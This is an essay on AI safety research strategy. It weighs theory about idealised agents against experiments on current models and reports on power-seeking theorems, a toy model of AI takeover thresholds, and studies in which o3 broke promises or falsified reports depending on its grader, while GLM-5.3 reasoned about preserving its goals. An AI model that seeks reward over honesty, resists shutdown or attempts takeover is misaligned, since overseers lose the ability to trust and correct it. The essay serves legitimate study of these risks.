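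His reason is that accurate thinking has a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic does, and many kinds of training teach parts of it. A system that has learned some of it will tend to learn the rest. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goals towards what its developers want, since a system can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal. Once it can reason well about consequences, it will see that shutdown would interfere with nearly any goal it has, so its trained habit of accepting shutdown will conflict with its reasoning.

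Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. In this scenario, once the AI's capabilities jump, the lessons that taught it not to fool itself still hold because they are part of thinking well, but the lessons about shutdown do not.

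His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, lists many reasons to expect disaster, and several concern the gap between today's models and stronger ones. A rapid gain in capability could break many of the assumptions behind earlier safety methods at once. Some problems might not appear beforehand, because a weak AI never has a real opportunity to overthrow its programmers.

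MIRI repeats this last point in *The Problem*, but its own examples complicate it. It cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which a model with secret instructions reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI warns that people dismiss this kind of behaviour because the first AIs to attempt it are bad at it. If that is right, at least some dangerous behaviour appears early in a weak form, which is what researchers need to study it in microcosm.

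Evolution is also only one case, and nobody supervised it. A commenter on Soares's post argues that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so we can't use the analogy to tell good proposals from bad ones. The same commenter asks why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently at about the time it learns to do science, even if the two skills are deeply related. Matter and energy are deeply related too, yet people gained vast amounts of energy in the industrial revolution without becoming able to create matter in bulk.

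*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. One argument for this claim is that recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI and how much it acts on its own. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

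Soares admits that, inconveniently, sceptics of his view will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the thresholds. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no such turn has followed, which counts a little against an early turn. But mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, and mastering mathematics does not by itself allow a system to reshape the world.

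None of this defends complete safety proofs. In a footnote, Soares calls seeking provable safety guarantees for AGI "silly", and he would settle for a system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A theorem about an idealised agent also has to carry over to real superintelligence. A break between weak and strong systems doesn't make that more likely, though it does make understanding intelligence before anyone builds a strong system more valuable.

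### What Google DeepMind assumes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind takes a mostly empirical approach. They acknowledge that some other approaches could provide more general theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. Their plan depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Consequence for safety research |
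|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental limits AI to human-level ability | People will need AI to help them oversee AI |
| Powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030 | Methods should be quick to add to current training |
| AI may speed up AI research, which speeds up AI further | AI may have to do some of the safety research |
| General capability won't jump far when inputs such as computing power grow gradually | Researchers can test their methods as capability grows, and need not plan for arbitrarily capable AI |

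The last assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that modest increases in inputs won't produce large jumps in capability. It doesn't limit how fast capability can change over time. If automated research multiplied those inputs a thousandfold in a month, capability could change enormously without contradicting the assumption.

Shah and colleagues agree with Soares that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. But they don't expect such a step, so they expect safety methods to carry over for the next several increases in scale. They make no promise about what comes after. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence to future work.

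They also have a second line of defence in case training fails. They treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, and limit and monitor what it can do. These measures need to keep up with the model's abilities, but they don't depend on its goals staying the same.

### Smooth progress, sudden changes

A smooth rise in capability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an AI values doing its job at 0.5, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If it always chooses the better option, it attempts a takeover only when it thinks its chance of success is above one half. Successive versions would therefore pass every test until one crosses that threshold and attempts a takeover, even if it is only slightly more capable than the last.

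This hard threshold comes from assuming that the AI chooses perfectly. Suppose instead that its choices are somewhat erratic, and that it attempts a takeover with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(p-0.5)}}$$

where $p$ is its estimated chance of success.

| Estimated chance of success | Attempts by a perfectly consistent AI | Attempts by an erratic AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 1.8% |
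| 40% | 0% | 12% |
| 60% | 100% | 88% |

Developers of the erratic AI would get a warning well before most attempts were likely to succeed, provided they ran enough tests and recognised what they saw. Developers of the idealised agent would get no warning. Real models are erratic, which favours the empirical approach, but they may become more consistent as they improve, and developers would then get less warning.

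Continuity also helps only if researchers measure the quantity that is changing. In this example, the AI's past behaviour is a poor guide, while its estimate of its own chances would show the danger increasing. The curves for over-optimised reward models extrapolated well partly because Gao and colleagues could measure the true score, which developers of a new system could not do.

### Why an optimal agent keeps its options open

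Theorists' best-known prediction about strong AI comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues. Turner and another co-author, Rohin Shah, later worked on DeepMind's plan. The paper's theorem, like Kosoy's regret bound, concerns Markov decision processes, and it assumes finitely many states.

Suppose a robot can turn left into a room with no way out, or right into a hallway with three more such rooms. Each room gives a fixed reward per step forever, and the robot weights future rewards heavily enough that the delay in the hallway doesn't affect which room is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The left room has the highest reward in 6 of them, so turning right is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters.

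The paper defines the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could get from there, over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $V^*_R$ is the highest achievable total of discounted rewards, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the left room has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

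The general result requires a kind of symmetry, in which the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Switching itself off usually leaves an agent with very few options, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. The strongest versions of the result, which concern where an agent settles in the long run, also require the agent to value the distant future almost as much as the present.

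Hendrycks and Mazeika criticized abstract research but credited this theorem with strengthening the case for concern about power-seeking. The theorem shows that an agent doesn't need a desire for power or a survival instinct to avoid shutdown. But three objections limit how far it applies to trained models.

One limitation is that the theorem counts reward functions, and developers don't choose those at random. If they deliberately give the left room the highest reward, an optimal robot turns left every time. The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most arrangements of the rewards, but it doesn't show how often developers would end up with one of those.

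The result also assumes that rewards depend on outcomes. Suppose the left room has three buttons that do nothing, and the robot is scored on its complete record of actions instead of where it ends up. There are now six possible records: left followed by one of three buttons, and right followed by one of three doors. If these get six different scores at random, the best record begins with a left turn half the time, and the tendency to turn right disappears. Developers do often train AI for outcomes, so the assumption is reasonable, but it may not always hold.

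The third objection is that trained models are not optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many imperfect decision-makers, as long as changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect them. But Turner has also been a leading critic of drawing conclusions about trained models from results about optimal agents. He argued in 2022 that a model can reliably do things that earn high reward without having any notion of reward, so knowing what would maximise its reward is not enough to predict what it will do.

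### Signs of the predicted behaviour

Theorists expected capable agents to protect their goals from change. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found something similar in a language model. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considers that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training.

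The goals that GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting were ones it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The transcripts show that a trained model can reason this way, but a few examples don't show how often it does or how much the reasoning affects its actions. The model might also have picked up the idea from human writing about AI, which would make its agreement with the theory weaker evidence than it looks.

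Theorists also expected a capable learner to work out how its rewards are produced and pursue them instead of the intended task, as AIXI would. This is hard to check by watching a model. As long as the grader, the automated process that scores the model in training, rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended task.

### A model that sides with its grader

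Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They generate thousands of fictional news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and the developer's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy trains on the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks, the measure is

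$$R(\text{grader: double, leadership: single})-R(\text{grader: single, leadership: double})$$

A positive gap means the model favors its grader's preference. The two preferences have to conflict in the documents because a model that learned only the grader's preference might attribute it to everyone else too.

Before using the method on a real training run, Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On three harder sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model. They may be right, since its preferences had moved towards users, but the check was not a complete success.

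They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. From each stage they made 36 retrained copies, covering three features of coding style, every pairing of four authorities (one a fictional European law included as a control), and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased from the early stages to the late ones. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about.

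Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
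|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke the promise at a high rate before it read any of the documents, and learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed that rate little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model mostly honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

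This supports the theorists on an important point. Anyone who had tested the early stage and assumed the result would hold would have badly underestimated how much the later model's honesty depended on its grader. The finding also suggests a way safety could fail without any leap in capability. A model that is honest because it expects to be graded on honesty can pass every honesty test, then behave differently once it believes nobody is grading. More tests won't necessarily help, because the model may pass those too.

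But an experiment on an existing system revealed the trend, and it gave numbers that a theorem about AIXI could not have given. It also showed that the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the difference between the two models matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to cheat.

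The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published on 4 December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it means that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model side with its grader. If a finding can fail to carry over between two language models of the same period, nobody should assume that it will carry over to a superintelligence.

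### A theory of training

Measurements like these show a trend without explaining it, so it is hard to know how far the trend will continue. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* gives this as a reason for changing the organisation's priorities. Apollo built its reputation on testing models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It now puts more effort into studying how trends such as longer training tasks shape behaviour, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". MIRI has long made a similar argument.

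The theory Apollo wants is about training, though, not ideal agents. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure what they previously argued about in words. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

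A much simpler calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model has a separate narrow habit for each kind of task, and also a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. All of them earn full reward, but the general habit starts out a millionth as strong as each narrow one. Training lasts 30 rounds, split equally among the kinds of task, and each round doubles the strength of every habit that earns reward in it. The general habit therefore doubles every round, while a narrow habit doubles only in rounds with its own kind of task.

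| Kinds of task | Doublings of each narrow habit | Doublings of the general habit | Final share of the general habit on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 3% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 51% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 99% |

The general habit comes to dominate even though it never earns more reward than the alternatives. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and more careful toy model, likewise found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety is required.

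This complicates safety research, because varied training is also a standard way to make good behaviour generalise. Whether it helps depends on which general habit it strengthens. In the calculation, a habit of doing what the developers intended would grow as fast as a habit of satisfying the grader if both earned the same reward, so the ratio between them would not change. To favour the intended habit, developers would have to find situations in which the grader's verdict differs from their intentions, and correct the grader so that it rewards the behaviour they intended.

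Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training set-ups and models, which shows that experiments can refute it. If its equations keep working as models grow, they will be a better basis for extrapolation than a trend line. But the equations describe selection by reward during training, so they would not cover a system that changed its own goals afterwards or one built by another method.

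### Repairs that work on larger models

A more direct way to study transfer is to develop a safety method on a small model and try it on a larger one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The researchers were AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and used the model's scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method.

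The best methods reduced the faults they targeted while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This is good evidence that some repairs survive a moderate increase in size. A thousandfold increase would take about four and a half steps of 4.7 times each. A method that lost a tenth of its remaining effect at each step would keep about 62% of its original effect, but one comparison can't show whether later steps would remove a tenth or all of it. Size is also only a rough proxy for capability, and all the models in the study were too weak to present the opportunities that worry Soares and Yudkowsky.

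Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks can measure them, which let them judge repairs by an objective score rather than by fallible human judgement. That makes the result more reliable for those faults but less informative about faults that nobody can measure. The o3 results raise a further doubt, because a larger model might score well on a deception benchmark by recognising what the benchmark rewards. The longer conversations are a partial check on this. A stronger check would be to give the repaired models opposing beliefs about their graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether they stayed honest.

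## How should effort be divided?

Neither experiments on current models nor theorems about idealised agents are sure to apply to a superintelligence, so almost everyone accepts some of each, and the disagreement is about how much. When Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that research on complete safety should not be the only approach, MIRI had already moved most of its effort to other things.

### Did the search for proofs ever dominate?

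Work on safety proofs could have dominated AI safety research only while the field was tiny. According to a 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, MIRI was for many years one of the few groups concerned with AI risk, but it mostly wrote about the problem, talked to influential people and helped run conferences. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013, with an agenda called Agent Foundations that includes the work on successors and logical induction.

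MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. By the end of 2016 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had awarded $7.1 million to 37 AI safety teams (*2016 Annual Report*, 2017). That total isn't divided by approach, so it doesn't show how much went to theory, but MIRI was no longer the only organization supporting AI safety research. In August 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would work on machine learning instead of theory.

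Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research was unusually thorough. MIRI chose five recent results for review, and the reviewers included Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and eight outside academics. One Open Philanthropy officer spent about 100 hours on the agenda. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

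MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. This makes their low opinion weaker evidence. One of the five results, logical induction, had not yet been written up. In 2017 Open Philanthropy changed its mind after an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very positively, and it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, but thought that research so different from everyone else's had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

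Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million in 2019, and MIRI (2020) announced a further $7.7 million the next year. The four grants total about $14.6 million. But MIRI had changed its main research programme in 2017, so most of this money arrived when Agent Foundations was no longer its first priority.

### The field in 2025

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of papers and blog posts by research agenda. Adding up the counts on the Shallow Review website, without the separate lists for AI companies, gives these totals:

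| Kind of work | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and monitoring models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Studying models' internal workings | 202 | 26% |
| Testing models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction, including guaranteed safe AI | 13 | 2% |

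Most of the theory has aims other than proving a superintelligence safe, such as explaining the behaviour of neural networks. The three agendas closest to MIRI's old programme (agent foundations, tiling agents and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda) have 20 entries in total, or 2.6% of all entries.

These counts measure effort only roughly. Some papers appear under more than one agenda, and a theorem may take longer to produce than an experiment. However, Shallow Review's *Methodology* says the reviewers went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where theorists often publish, so the counts may favour theory.

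Far fewer people also appear to work on theory than on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models until their outputs look right. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment. Its estimates for eight of the nine theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, and it gives none for the ninth, agent foundations. Theory's share of the field could have shrunk even if nobody left. If the field grows by 20% a year, as the reviewers estimate, a team that stays the same size loses half its share in under four years.

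Planning for the worst case is much more common than theory. The review labels each agenda by the difficulty of the problem it is meant to handle, and the agendas labelled "worst case" have 175 entries, about three quarters of them outside theory. The non-theory entries include 22 on AI control, where researchers assume that a model is actively trying to get around its safeguards and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. A researcher who expects a hostile AI therefore has plenty of empirical work to choose from.

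Governments still fund some work on proofs. The UK AI Security Institute funds an agenda on asymptotic guarantees, which has between five and ten staff and includes Buhl and colleagues' work on debate. This agenda is based on the premise that formal verification may be too hard. The institute and ARIA both help to fund Kosoy's agenda, which has about three people. ARIA has since moved money into tools for proving properties of software.

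Security experts also want proofs, but of a limited kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists. It ranks formal verification ninth for importance, behind measures such as permission rules for AI agents and special hardware to protect model weights, and does not place it among the six most cost-effective priorities. It proposes using formal verification to prevent specific actions, such as an AI copying data out of a secure system without permission. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company that could profit from this recommendation, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking only compares security measures with one another, so it is little help in deciding how to divide safety research, but it does suggest demand for proofs about existing systems.

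### MIRI's change of course

In 2017, MIRI began a mostly unpublished programme to find new foundations for AI that would make it easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly to influence the first AGI systems. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the organisation was looking for "new angles of attack".

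This concerned a separate programme from MIRI's theory of idealised agents, though people sometimes take it as MIRI's verdict on that theory. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

MIRI later made a larger change. Its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) made policy and public communication its main priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of the staff had not expected GPT-4 to be so impressive, or politicians and the public to take the danger so seriously. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was AGI in nine years. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought Agent Foundations least likely to help if AGI arrived within 20 years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new hope of an international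 agreement to halt frontier AI for long enough to find a realistic way forward.

MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024, saying that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes" (MIRI, 2024). Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding.

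MIRI is in good financial health. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, but it now supports only "a small amount" of alignment research in-house. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, short of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two more gifts, of $10 million and $2.9 million, early the next year.

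### Was it the research or the deadline?

Some of the doubt about this research concerned the research itself, not only the lack of time. MIRI is campaigning for a halt to AI development, and a commenter on the June 2024 newsletter asked why it wouldn't keep sponsoring the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular, but added that they were personally glad the work existed. Open Philanthropy had also judged progress to be limited in 2016, when the deadline looked further away.

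Still, MIRI's departure does little to support the case for experiments. In 2020 MIRI said that losing faith in its own programme had not made it more hopeful about the alternatives. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make humans more intelligent, a view that counts against testing language models as much as against proving theorems.

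Whether there is enough time also depends on how fast the work can go. Another commenter on the newsletter wanted theorists to be ready for a time when AI could help with their research. AI can now help find proofs, though this became possible only after MIRI made its decision. AI progress may leave fewer years for theory but let theorists prove more in each year.

### A simple model

A small calculation makes the choice clearer. Call theory about idealised, unlimited agents "limit theory", and suppose that it is the only work that will help with probability $p$. Otherwise, only empirical safety work will help. Limit theory gets a share $x$ of the effort, and results grow with the square root of effort, so four times as much work produces twice as much progress. The expected benefit is

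$$p\sqrt{x}+(1-p)\sqrt{1-x}$$

At the best division, a little more effort is worth the same on either side:

$$\frac{p}{2\sqrt{x}}=\frac{1-p}{2\sqrt{1-x}}$$

Solving for $x$ gives

$$x=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

| Chance that only limit theory helps | Best share for limit theory | Loss if it gets nothing | Loss if it gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 20% | 6% | 3% | 14% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 7% |
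| 40% | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 0% |

In this model, limit theory should get most of the effort only if it has a more than 50% chance of being the only work that helps. For anyone who puts that chance below about 29%, giving it half the effort is worse than giving it none. Small errors in the split hardly matter, since at a 20% chance, giving limit theory 8% of the effort loses only about 0.1% of the benefit compared with the best split.

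We can also run the model backwards to infer $p$ from a given share. If the best share were the 2.6% of papers in the three agendas closest to MIRI's, $p$ would be about 14%, and if it were the 8.4% of papers in all theory, $p$ would be about 23%. Nobody chose those shares with such a formula, and $p$ is a matter of judgement that no experiment can measure directly.

The best share also depends on the square-root assumption. If results grew with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling added the same amount, the best share would equal $p$, which at $p = 0.2$ means 20% instead of 6%. If results grew with effort to the power 0.75, so that extra work stayed productive for longer, the best share would be only 0.4%. A field should therefore spread its effort more evenly when returns diminish faster in each area.

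### Deadlines, neglect and combined work

Time enters the model as the chance of finishing. Suppose that limit theory produces usable results in time with probability $s$, and empirical work does so with probability $t$. The best division then satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{p\,s}{(1-p)\,t}\right)^2$$

If someone thinks theory and empirical work are equally likely to be the kind that helps, then $p = 0.5$. If theory has a 20% chance of finishing in time and empirical work has an 80% chance, theory's best share of effort falls from 50% to 6%. A long pause that let both finish would raise it back to 50%. The commenter's question to MIRI was therefore a good one, because the reasons for a pause are also reasons to have theorists available to use it.

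Short timelines probably lower $p$ too, because an AI that arrives within a few years is more likely to resemble today's models, which makes experiments on those models more informative.

Neglect affects where the next researcher or dollar should go. With $p = 0.2$, if limit theory had 1% of the effort, a small addition to it would be worth about 2.5 times as much as the same addition to empirical work. At 2.6%, it would be worth about 1.5 times as much, and at 8.4%, slightly less than the addition to empirical work. Whether theory is neglected today therefore depends a lot on what counts as theory. Because neglect raises the value of additional work, a person can sensibly spend a whole career on theory while believing that 94% of the field should do something else.

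The model assumes a fixed pool of effort, which may be wrong. Open Philanthropy thought that supporting MIRI would add researchers to the field without drawing many away from leading AI laboratories. If a mathematician would otherwise leave safety research, funding them to prove theorems takes money away from empirical work, but not researchers.

The largest change comes from cases where neither kind of work is enough alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only limit theory helps, a 40% chance that only empirical work does, and a 50% chance that success needs both. If the benefit in the last case is the product of the two results, the expected benefit is

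$$0.1\sqrt{x}+0.4\sqrt{1-x}+0.5\sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

Limit theory is still only a quarter as likely as empirical work to be enough on its own, but its best share of the effort rises from 6% to about 35%.

That argument holds only to the extent that the two kinds of work are connected. Experimenters can get training rules to try from theorems about debate, and can then test whether real judges and models meet the theorems' conditions. The theorem about power-seeking gave researchers a behaviour to look for. It is much harder to see how an experimenter would use a proof about AIXI. If theory and experiments improve each other, that is a reason to fund testable theory, most of which does not try to establish complete safety.

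### Who wants more theory, and who wants less?

A commenter on MIRI's strategy update argues for many more attempts at the basic problem. The commenter counts only 10 to 20 people who have tried to develop an original approach, and many of them share the same background assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. Conceptual breakthroughs can also come suddenly. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein published special relativity, and Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas but never took the last step.

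The point about numbers is strong, because 20 people with similar assumptions have explored very little. The example from physics is less helpful. Physicists learned that something was wrong with their concepts when careful experiments failed to find the ether, but theorists of superintelligence have no such experiments yet. Still, the commenter asks only for more of the portfolio "on the margin" to go to people with their own approaches.

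Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented from the new strategy for a different reason. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to use its experience with Agent Foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards. Under her plan, theorists would have kept working, but on questions that regulators and AI companies were already asking.

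People who want less theory, such as Google DeepMind's safety researchers, mostly argue that time is short. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda would matter if deep learning soon produced powerful AI, and it now looks likely to do so. But they were judging only that agenda, and some thought other versions of MIRI's research could be valuable. Their doubts are no reason to cut work on theories of how training shapes a model's goals, because such theories become more useful if powerful AI does come from deep learning.
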